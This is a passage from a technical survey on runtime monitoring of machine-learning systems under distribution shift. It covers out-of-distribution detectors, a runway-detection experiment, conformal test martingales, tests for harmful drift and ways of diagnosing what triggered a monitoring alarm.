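On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best such detector missed 51% of the images when it used an outside list written largely by another AI model. When Rozumnyi and colleagues put the correct names on the list, the miss rate fell to 6%. So the model could already tell the images apart but lacked the right names. The taxiing aircraft's monitor had the same problem with skid marks, which it could handle only after people had added them to its inputs. The 51% figure is more relevant to a condition that nobody has thought of.

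Results also vary a lot with the kind of novelty and the kind of image. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a vision-language detector that missed 18% of texture images but 61% of NINCO images. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested detectors based on CLIP, an early vision-language model, on more specialised images. CLIP classified only 20% of the ordinary images correctly, and the detectors based on it generally did worse than specialised ones. A good score on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on images from a runway camera, and engineers would have to test it on their own images.

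### Three monitors on the runway network

The runway experiment, published in April 2026, tested monitors on a task closer to deployment. Dario and colleagues ran a small version of YOLOv5, a fast object detector, on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had never seen. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew one that matched the true box too loosely. A match required the area shared by the two boxes to be at least 70% of the area they covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50%. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

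Three monitors then worked in series:

1. An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing cone. It could not check the weather, because the dataset has no weather records.
2. An appearance monitor applied limits to the four image properties.
3. A box monitor checked the logits behind each detection against clusters of boxes, drawn around the training detections that had been correct.

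All the figures in the results are shares of the 2,212 images:

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and appearance | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Appearance and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
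| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about 48% of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. This is only a little better than chance, since rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught about 40.8% of the errors.

The box monitor was best at picking out the network's errors. The network was wrong on about 38% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 20.2% of the whole set. For the appearance monitor the figure was 21%, so its alarms were almost no help in telling whether the network was wrong. The ODD monitor rejected images from outside the landing cone, where the network was wrong on 22% of images, compared with about 20% inside. A written limit can therefore be sensible for the aircraft but have little to do with where the network fails. On the German drone, however, the network did much better inside the ODD than outside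 it.

Dario and colleagues correctly stress that the gains from the three monitors nearly add up, which suggests that the monitors catch different errors. However, three unrelated monitors with the same individual rates would together have caught about 51% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce the system's availability too much for safety-critical use.

For a second test they altered the same images with five simulated disturbances at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect. A selection of the results shows how differently the other two monitors behaved:

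| Simulated condition | Network wrong | Appearance alarms | Box alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 12.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 14.3% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Light sensor noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 15.3% |
| Heavy sensor noise | 81.6% | 100% | 13.2% |

The appearance monitor is a poor safeguard against the network's errors in heavy fog, where the network was still right about 71% of the time. But its alarm rate closely tracks the density of the fog, rising from 19% in clear images to 95% in the thickest fog.

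The monitor detects fog well, but its alarm does not identify the cause, since light sensor noise triggered even more alarms. To find the cause, engineers would have to check which of the four properties went out of range or look at the images themselves. Medium frosted blur produced no more alarms than unaltered images did, even though it almost doubled the network's error rate. At that strength, the blur leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their normal ranges.

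The box monitor's rate barely changed. In heavy sensor noise it caught only about 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that it examines the network's detections, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

### Is unfamiliarity the wrong target?

Guérin and colleagues think that monitors should look for errors directly. They first object that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. In one example, they brightened test images until the network's accuracy dropped by about 13%, but it was still right more than 80% of the time. People can disagree about whether those images count as out-of-distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can check whether the network was wrong.

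Their second complaint would apply even if the boundary were clear. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of each image, and paired it with two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The sets contained new kinds of object, altered images, or images manipulated by an attacker. In most of the tests with new objects, the perfect detector let through more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors happened on familiar images. It let through a larger share in the other tests. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly. They then ranked six real detectors by how well they detected unfamiliar images and by how well they caught errors, and the two rankings differed.

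Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, since even an error by the network may not harm the system. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. A run counted as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre. In many settings, the movements became very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed comfortably upright.

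Their alternative monitor predicts whether the system is about to break a safety rule. For a simulated car, it works like this:

1. Predict the car's path over the next five time steps.
2. Find the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtract the required minimum, which gives the safety margin.
3. Raise an alarm if that margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.
4. Compare earlier predictions with what happened. If they were too optimistic too often, increase the allowance.

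In tests with missing or noisy distance readings, or with more traffic than in training, this monitor caught a larger share of coming violations than the alternatives in nearly every case. But Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle without error. An unmapped obstacle, which is the kind of surprise an unanticipated environment produces, would break that assumption.

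The objection seems right for a monitor used as a guard, since the appearance monitor shows that an unfamiliar input may have little to do with an error. But the case for targeting errors is easiest to make where researchers have labels. Cheng and colleagues note that a perception system in operation has no correct answer to compare its output with, so a monitor has to infer errors indirectly. Engineers can check how well it does this only on conditions they have already collected and labelled, which by definition exclude unanticipated ones.

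### Whether harmless novelty is worth knowing about

Someone who uses the monitor to learn about the environment can reply that an unfamiliar input is informative even when it is harmless. The fog results partly support this. Between clear images and medium fog, the network's error rate rose by only 6 percentage points, while the appearance monitor's alarm rate rose by almost 60. A team that tracked only errors would need many labelled images to notice the change, but the alarm rate can be measured without labels and rises while the network is still mostly right.

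The cart and pole example supports this too. The controller coped with many changes, but it tended to do worse as gravity increased and at certain pole lengths. If conditions drifted towards one of those settings, an alarm at a harmless stage would give engineers time to find the limit before the pole fell. Lin and colleagues' own monitor stores the cases where its predictions were badly off and uses them for later training.

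A safety case is the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Hodge and colleagues point out that its claims hold only for a defined operating context, and they want the running system to log any evidence that would invalidate the argument. Even a harmless departure from that context may be such evidence, since the tests behind the safety case did not cover it.

But the reply holds only if an alarm indicates novelty, and Li and colleagues say that most detectors don't measure it. A confidence score can trigger an alarm on an ordinary image because the image is ambiguous. A feature distance can miss a new object because the network never learned what distinguishes it. The reply is therefore stronger for monitors that examine the input directly than for those that rely on the deployed network's features or outputs. Features from a separate general-purpose model such as DINOv3 may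 be a good compromise, because they can represent the content of a scene without depending on the deployed network's mistakes.

Li and colleagues also warn against training the deployed network to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A network they trained this way got better at flagging most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. That loss would outweigh the gain for a camera that has to work in unusual light, and a separate monitor avoids it.

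Even a monitor that reads only the input can raise alarms that are hard to interpret. The appearance monitor flagged 19% of the unaltered runway images, far more than expected from limits set at the 1% quantile. The test images came from other runways and included approaches from outside the landing cone, so some of those alarms may reflect real differences from the training data. Others may be false alarms, raised when nothing relevant had changed, and the experiment does not separate the two kinds.

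That background rate limits how much engineers can learn from one alarm. An alarm from this monitor is about five times as likely in heavy fog as in clear conditions. If one image in a hundred came from heavy fog and the rest were clear, a single alarm would raise the probability of fog from 1% to only about 5%. A jump in the alarm rate from 19% to 95% over several hundred images would be far more convincing, so engineers who want evidence about the environment pool many scores.

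## Detecting change across a stream of inputs

Suppose a detector flags 95% of novel inputs and 1% of ordinary ones. If novel inputs rise from almost none to 30% of the stream, the flagged share rises from about 1% to about 29% (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 1%), a change that anyone who plots the daily count of flags will notice.

Pooling also lets detectors that are nearly useless on single inputs reveal a change in the stream. Suppose another detector flags 30% of novel inputs and 20% of ordinary ones. The same change in the stream raises the share of inputs it flags from 20% to only 23%. Over 100 inputs, that share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, which hides the rise. Over 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.4 points, so a 3-point rise is strong evidence of a change.

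Counting alarms ignores how low each score was, so most tests for distribution shift work on the scores themselves.

### Comparing a new batch with an old one

The simplest test checks whether a recent batch could come from the same distribution as a reference batch from a time when the system worked as intended. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for scores. For every possible value, it compares the share of each batch at or below that value, then takes the largest gap. If both batches come from the same distribution and each has 1,000 scores, the gap exceeds about 0.06 only 5% of the time.

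For text or images, a test can use nearest neighbours instead of a single score. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools a reference batch with a new batch and counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is also a reference point. If the batches are equally large and nothing has changed, the count should be about half the number of reference points. A much higher count means that the old and new points are separated. The test compares the count with what a random relabelling of the points would give.

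Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared batches of real prompts from a collection of a million messages that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They took 1,000 prompts from each batch and computed MAUVE, a measure of overlap that is near 1 for similar collections of text and near 0 for very different ones. They also trained some small language models on the old prompts and others on prompts from the new period, user group or place, then had GPT-4o judge which model answered the new prompts better.

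| Old and new prompts differ in | Average overlap | Model trained on new data won | Model trained on old data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Across 192 such pairings, the old-data models lost 73% of comparisons on average. This figure measures how often they lost, not how much quality fell, and the comparisons over time were fairly close. The overlap was also a poor predictor of losses. Prompts differed slightly more over time than between user groups, but the old-data models lost twice as often between user groups. One likely reason is that the newer models in the time comparison had also trained on the earlier months. In the time comparison, both the shift and the losses grew as the gap between training and use got longer.

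Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the prompts and found that later ones tended to be longer and to include explicit instructions about format. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the rules for refusing requests as other sources of drift in such a service.

Repeating a batch test raises the chance of at least one false alarm, meaning an alarm when the distribution has not changed. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run every day on fresh data, has a 51% chance of at least one within two weeks and a 95% chance within 60 days. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) monitors a language model that chooses between options, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on recent scores, a test on the mix of the last 50 decisions, and a running-sum test called CUSUM. To limit false alarms, it sets the alarm levels so that at most 5% of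 simulated streams without a shift ever trigger one. This limit holds in real use only if the real stream resembles the simulated ones and runs no longer than they do.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A sequential test lets engineers look at the evidence after every input, for as long as they like. One widely studied kind is the conformal test martingale, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the stream has changed:

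1. Give the new input a score by a fixed rule, such as one of the familiarity scores for single inputs.
2. Rank it among the earlier scores to get a p-value.
3. Multiply the stake by an amount that depends on the p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The p-value is

p = (number of lower scores + u × number of equal scores) / total number of scores

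The new score counts in the total and as equal to itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 4 of 499 earlier scores are lower than the new one, p is between 0.008 and 0.01. As long as nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The bet is fair if the multiplier averages 1 over that range. One fair bet is

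multiplier = 0.5 × p^(−0.5)

| p-value | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the stake from 1 to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, past a threshold of 100. A p-value of 0.5 shrinks the stake by about 30%. This bet belongs to the family θ × p^(θ−1), which Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) use in their simulations in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. They divide the stake among several values of θ because a bet that suits one kind of change may do badly on another.

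The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 result. If 1,000 gamblers each start with one unit, bet on separate streams that never change, and stop on reaching 100 units, their final total cannot average more than 1,000 units, because the bets are fair. It would if more than ten of them reached 100 on average. The chance that a given gambler ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, however long the stream runs and however often anyone looks. In general, a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) improves on this threshold by calibrating it on reference data.

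All this assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely as long as nothing has changed. Consecutive frames from a runway camera are not exchangeable, because they show the same runway in the same light. One ordinary landing in slightly dim light could produce thirty low scores in a row and set off the alarm. Using a single score per landing would help with this assumption, but seasonal changes would still violate it.

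The choice of bet also determines which changes the test can find. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) simulates scores that keep the same average but become more spread out. Tests that bet on scores moving up or down almost never detected this change within 1,000 inputs, while a bet on how far scores fall from the middle of the old range detected it almost every time. Splitting the stake equally between the two kinds of bet worked nearly as well as the better one in each case. This seems sensible for unanticipated conditions, since nobody knows in advance how the scores will change.

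### Keeping new data out of the reference

In the original method, every new score joins the reference set, including the novel scores that follow a change, so later novel inputs start to look normal. Suppose the set holds 100 ordinary scores and then gains 100 novel ones, all lower. The next novel input ranks in the lower half, so its p-value is equally likely to fall above or below 0.25, and the gambler loses money when it falls above. The problem is worst when the change comes early, while the reference set is still small.

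Freezing the reference set prevents this but creates another difficulty. If the frozen scores happen to be unusually high, ordinary inputs will keep looking low, and the gambler will get rich although nothing has changed. Shaer, Bar and colleagues, who proposed a frozen-reference test earlier in 2026, charge a tax on every bet to cover this error. Kuang and Xia instead work out exactly how the odds should move. The n frozen scores divide the range into n + 1 slots. When new input number t arrives, the probability that it lands in a given slot is

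(1 + number of earlier new scores in that slot) / (n + t)

Three frozen scores create four slots, and the first new score has a 1/4 probability of landing in each. If it lands in the lowest slot, that slot is probably wider than it looked, so the probability that the next score lands there rises to 2/5, and the probability for each of the other slots falls to 1/5. The gambler bets against these updated odds, which keeps the game fair without a tax.

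The gain is large when reference data are scarce. Kuang and Xia tested the methods on small photographs with heavy corruption such as noise or blur, using the uncertainty of an image classifier as the score. This is how many corrupted images each method needed before it had raised an alarm in 80% of trials:

| Frozen or initial reference images | Updated odds | Taxed bets | Growing reference |
|---|---|---|---|
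| 20 | 28 | More than 5,000 | 176 |
| 30 | 23 | 3,757 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 94 | 40 |

With 1,000 reference scores and simulated data, the advantage over taxed bets shrank to between 10% and 23% fewer inputs.

A small reference set also limits the chance of detection for every test that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and their average moves by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference scores and a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, Kuang and Xia's formula gives at most a 72% chance of detection, even if monitoring never ends. Longer monitoring improves the estimate of the new distribution, but the old one is still known only from those 20 scores. With 100 reference scores, the maximum chance of detection rises above 99.9%. Teams that want to use monitors to discover unanticipated environments should therefore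 keep plenty of data from the design stage.

### Changes that come after a long quiet period

A fair bet multiplies the stake by 1 on average, but it does so through a few large wins and many small losses. With the bet 0.5 × p^(−0.5), a typical stake shrinks by about 18% per input while nothing changes. After 100 such inputs, a stake that started at 1 has fallen to about 0.000000004. The stake then needs about 15 inputs with a p-value of 0.01 to reach the threshold of 100, instead of the three it would have needed at the start.

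Resetting the stake to 1 whenever it gets small would break the guarantee, because it would give the gambler unlimited free money. The usual remedy is to split the original stake among many gamblers, with one starting to bet at each input. The shares add up to 1, so the game as a whole is still fair, and the gambler who starts just after the change still has their full share.

The shares have to shrink over time, but they can do so slowly. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, give the gambler who starts at input s a share of

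ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

Applying those shares to the same simple bet shows how much restarts help:

| Quiet inputs before the change | Inputs with p = 0.01 needed, one gambler | Inputs needed, with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | At most 4 |
| 100 | About 15 | At most 8 |
| 1,000 | About 123 | At most 10 |
| 10,000 | About 1,203 | At most 12 |

Delays in the published experiments follow the same pattern but are longer, because the changes are less extreme and the bets more cautious. Liu and colleagues simulated scores whose average moved by one standard deviation. The older taxed test took a median of 24 inputs to detect an immediate change and 216 when the change followed 4,000 quiet inputs. They also tested photographs, using 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption began. Their restarted test needed 51 inputs to detect the corruption, and the older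 test needed 245. The older test was quicker when only 125 clean images preceded the corruption, because its settings included a warm-up period that suited that length.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the original method's detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period before the change. In one of their simulations, restarts made detection about 350 times faster when the change came at the latest point they tested. That comparison used a single aggressive bet, so the speedup is an extreme case. Restarts still look essential for a system that works normally for months before its environment changes.

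### Two ways to limit false alarms

The guarantee described so far limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. The other common guarantee concerns the average run length, which is the average number of inputs before the first false alarm on a stream that never changes.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that any test with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A test with a 99% chance of never raising one therefore has an infinite average run length.

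A test can control the average run length by adding a new gambler with a stake of 1 at every input and raising an alarm when the gamblers' combined money reaches a threshold c. The first guarantee rules out adding money this way. While nothing changes, the expected total grows by 1 per input, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least c inputs. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the two guarantees on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and correct outputs changed. A test that allowed a false alarm every 20,000 inputs on average detected the change 12% to 18% sooner than one with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

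Liu and colleagues show that a test with a fixed limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm has to become more cautious as it runs, so its detection delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change. Tests that control the average run length, meaning the average time until a false alarm, do not have this problem.

A test can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a test that raises a false alarm on the first input half the time, and otherwise after 20,000 inputs, has an average run length of about 10,000. The restarted tests in Bhattacharyya and Ramdas have an extra guarantee against this. If their average run length is set to at least 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 inputs is at most 1%.

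The choice of guarantee depends on what happens after an alarm. The strict limit makes sense if an alarm grounds a fleet, although it applies to each monitor separately, so 1,000 aircraft with a 1% limit each could still produce ten false alarms. If an alarm only prompts an engineer to look at some images, an occasional false alarm is acceptable in return for faster detection and a test that can restart afterwards.

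### Testing for harmful shift

Every test so far is for any change in the scores, harmful or not. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that detecting a shift in the inputs does not show how it affects the model. A test for harmful shift has to measure or estimate the model's error.

If the correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, the gambler can bet on the errors directly. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the multiplier

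1 + λ × (z − ε)

where z is the loss on one input (1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer), ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, an error multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10% the bet is fair. At 30% the stake typically reaches 10 after about 15 inputs, which is the threshold for a 10% limit on false alarms (here, alarms when the error rate has never exceeded ε).

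Timans and colleagues tried betting tests on satellite images, with a classifier trained on 11 years of data and monitored over the next five. They also tracked the running average of the loss, which followed the true error rate closely but raised false alarms too often. The betting tests stayed within their false-alarm limit but took longer to detect a change. Using only the most recent inputs speeds up detection, but it causes more false alarms when a short run of inputs is misleading.

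Correct answers are often scarce, so some monitors also use inputs that have none. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. A second model supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled inputs, and the labelled inputs are used to correct its bias. Suppose the error rate on the unlabelled inputs is 12% according to the synthetic labels. On the labelled inputs, the synthetic labels give an error rate of 15%, but the true rate is 20%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (20% − 15%), or 17%. The monitor raises an alarm once the estimates show with high confidence that the error rate, averaged since monitoring began, exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

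They tested the method on photographs with gradually increasing noise, and on a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200:

| | Photographs | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error passes the tolerance | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm with real and synthetic labels | About 760 | About 500 |
| Alarm with real labels only | About 800 | About 530 |
| Alarm with no real labels | None during the test | – |

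The synthetic labels saved a modest 30 to 40 steps. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A better second model helped more. For the language model, the alarm came, on average, at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with labels from a much smaller model.

Averaging the error since the start also delays detection after a long stable period, whatever the test. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 10,000 inputs and then rises to 25%, and the tolerated increase is 5 percentage points. The average does not pass 10% until more than 3,300 inputs after the change. Timans and colleagues avoid this delay by testing the current error rate instead of the average.

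Prinster and colleagues let the monitor adapt to mild shifts. Their example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If new patients are younger than before, the inputs change but the predictions stay reliable, because the training data include many young patients. The monitor gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new patients, and raises an alarm only if the tool's errors still look unusual after this adjustment.

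In an experiment on US medical spending data, the shift made the model's prediction intervals more reliable, if anything. An ordinary conformal test still raised an alarm, but the adaptive one did not. On photographs, the adaptive test raised an alarm only at the strongest level of brightening, not at mild or moderate levels. When the relation between inputs and correct outputs changed, it took an average of 116 to 190 inputs to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracks the error rate directly.

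Adapting suits a monitor meant to protect the system, but it would hide harmless changes from anyone using the monitor to learn about the environment. A second test, which looks only at the inputs, triggers the adaptation. Engineers should log its result even when the main alarm stays silent. Comparing that result with the alarm also gives a first hint of the cause.

Without current labels, a monitor has to estimate harm indirectly. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a separate model to predict the deployed model's errors. Leest and colleagues reproduce the observed shift on older, labeled data and measure how the model performs there. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns pretrained models for tabular data, describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if a test for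 any shift and an estimate of harm both exceed their thresholds. If the two checks have false-alarm rates of 5% and 2% on an unchanged stream, the combined rate is at most 2%. After a harmless shift, the combined rate has no fixed limit, but the harm check can still only remove alarms that the shift test would raise alone.

These methods are weakest in conditions that nobody anticipated. An error predictor may mistake the new road for a runway, just as the camera's network does, and the older labelled data cannot reproduce the road because none of those images contain it. A test for any shift might still detect that something has changed, and labelling even a few dozen of the new images would show whether the network is getting them wrong.

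## Working out what an alarm means

A test on a stream of inputs can show that they have changed, but not why. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, describe a shopping website where a model predicts which customers are about to leave. The logs suddenly show fewer page visits by younger users, and a monitor raises an alarm. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which does no harm. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed the format of a data table, in which case the drop exists only in the logs. To tell these causes apart, engineers have to check things the monitor doesn't measure, such as error logs, the age of the stored data and the dates of campaigns.

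### Five rival explanations

For a system with sensors, the main explanations for an alarm are:

- chance, when ordinary inputs happen to get unusual scores
- a faulty sensor, such as a camera with a scratched lens
- a change in the software or data pipeline, such as a new image-compression setting
- a known condition that was rare in the training data
- an unanticipated condition

Different evidence separates each pair. In this table, "a real condition" means a condition in the outside world, whether rare or unanticipated:

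| Explanations | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|
| Chance or a faulty sensor | Chance alarms are spread across all cameras. A faulty camera keeps producing them. |
| Chance or a software change | After a software change, the alarm rate jumps on the release date and stays high. |
| Chance or a real condition | With a real condition, the flagged images share a visible feature, and new images with that feature also raise alarms. |
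| A faulty sensor or a software change | A fault affects one unit and goes away when someone swaps the part. A software change affects every unit with the new version. |
| A faulty sensor or a real condition | With a real condition, other vehicles at the same place and time also raise alarms. |
| A software change or a real condition | Engineers run the stored raw images through the old version. If the alarms disappear, the software caused them. |
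| A rare known condition or an unanticipated one | A rare condition appears in the operational design domain (ODD) or in a few training images. An unanticipated one appears in neither. |

More deployment data can't distinguish between the last pair, because the difference lies in what the designers wrote down and collected. The other checks can mislead when causes coincide, for instance if a software release goes out in the week of the first snow.

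Practitioners quoted in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found it easy to detect shifts but hard to tell technical failures from harmless changes. They asked analysts who follow the business closely, but had no system for recording outside events. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found that detection is largely automated while investigation still relies heavily on people. None of the sources covered a whole production system, which makes it hard to trace a problem from end to end. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

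*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic search for the cause. Engineers draw a map of what causes what, then ask which subsystem the shift came from, which component inside it could be at fault, and whether a change in the outside world could explain it.

The search depends on separating a change in a cause from a change in its effect. Say older users make 10 visits a week and younger users make 4. If the share of younger users rises from 20% to 50%, the average falls from 8.8 visits to 7, although neither group behaves differently. If the average falls to 7 while the age mix stays the same, something else has changed, such as the users' behaviour or the way the software counts visits. The procedure can also return "cannot determine". It is still a proposal, and the researchers list controlled experiments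 as the next step.

### What combinations of monitors suggest

A team that runs several kinds of monitor can get a first hint about what an alarm means by looking at which monitors raised one. The table is our own synthesis, and each row gives a starting hypothesis to check against the five explanations.

| Pattern | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ODD alarm | The system has crossed a known limit | An approach from outside the landing cone |
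| ODD alarm, out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor silent | The limit may be tighter than the model needs | The same approach, if the training images include similar ones |
| OOD alarm, ODD monitor silent | A gap in the training data or in the written conditions | Snow beside a clean runway |
| Stream alarm, no rise in single-input alarms | A changed mix of familiar inputs | Many more landings in the late afternoon |
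| Incidents, every monitor silent | A blind spot | A new road that both the network and the monitors treat as a runway |

A silent ODD monitor can be misleading. The one in the runway experiment could not check the weather, so it would stay silent in fog. An OOD alarm would then seem to indicate a gap in the written conditions, when the aircraft had actually crossed a known limit.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how a changed mix of situations can cause trouble. It affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company's driverless taxis already treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they got through 7,000 of them that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the cars occasionally sent the company a request to confirm their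 choice. So many requests arrived at once that the company could not keep up, and it told the fleet to pull over and park (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

Each of those junctions was a known condition on its own, so a monitor that scores single inputs would have been unlikely to raise an alarm. A count of confirmation requests per minute would have revealed the change. The outage also exposed an assumption about how many cars would need help at the same time. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet and society, clearing such gridlock may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent of the others.

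### Pairing an input monitor with an output monitor

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses two monitors to tell a failing sensor from a new environment. Its main example is a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The input monitor checks the camera images, and the output monitor checks the network's estimates. If the camera degrades, the images get grainier, but the distribution of estimates should stay about the same. At a new airport, the images and estimates both change, partly because the runway has a different width. An alarm from the input monitor alone therefore suggests a bad camera, while an alarm from the output monitor suggests a new environment.

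Each monitor trains a small network to look at two samples and guess which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time. The monitor bets on the guesses, and after n guesses, of which S were correct, a stake of 1 has become

stake = e^S / ((1 + e) / 2)^n

A correct guess multiplies the stake by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54, so the bet is fair when the network's guesses are no better than chance. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100 times its starting value, which takes at least 13 correct guesses.

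In 100 trials, the method needed an average of 14.9 samples to detect camera noise, which is close to that minimum, and 21.7 to detect a switch to New York's JFK airport. An older conformal test needed 38.1 and 62.8, respectively. Neither raised an alarm when there was no shift.

The researchers then measured how much a correct diagnosis helps. The right response to noise was to replace the camera, and the right response to the new airport was to retrain with extra weight on recent samples. The table gives the mean squared error of the network's estimates, which was 0.17 before either change:

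| Response | Camera noise | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retraining with equal weight on all samples | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| The fix for the other problem | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| The correct fix | 0.175 | 0.225 |

Replacing a healthy camera at the new airport did almost nothing. Retraining on noisy images was also the wrong fix, but it halved the error. A team that saw that improvement might think it had found the cause and leave the bad camera in place.

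In a longer simulation, the aircraft never crashed when engineers applied the matching fix after each alarm. With a fixed maintenance schedule that applied every fix, it crashed between 3.5 and 5.6 times on average over 1,000 steps. But the average error was lower with the schedule when maintenance was twice as frequent as the shifts.

The diagnosis is less clear-cut than the basic idea suggests, because both monitors eventually raise an alarm. Noisy images spoil the network's estimates, so the outputs change too. In a further experiment the researchers added a monitor for brightness and recorded the average number of samples before each alarm:

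| Change | Input monitor | Output monitor | Brightness monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 15.5 | 26.2 | No alarm |
| New airport | 22.7 | 16.4 | No alarm |
| Brightness | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 |

The diagnosis comes from whichever monitor raises an alarm first. This diagnosis was correct every time for noise and for the new airport, and 89% of the time for brightness.

A weakness of the method is that it chooses only among causes that have a monitor, so it will tend to attribute an unanticipated condition to one of those. In the brightness results, without the third monitor, the input monitor would usually have been first, and engineers would have replaced a working camera because the light had changed.

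Hindy and colleagues also tested the original pair on a real robot that floats over a granite table, where it again beat the older test. However, the "new environment" was only a new starting position, which is a mild case of an unanticipated environment.

### Later ways to narrow down the cause

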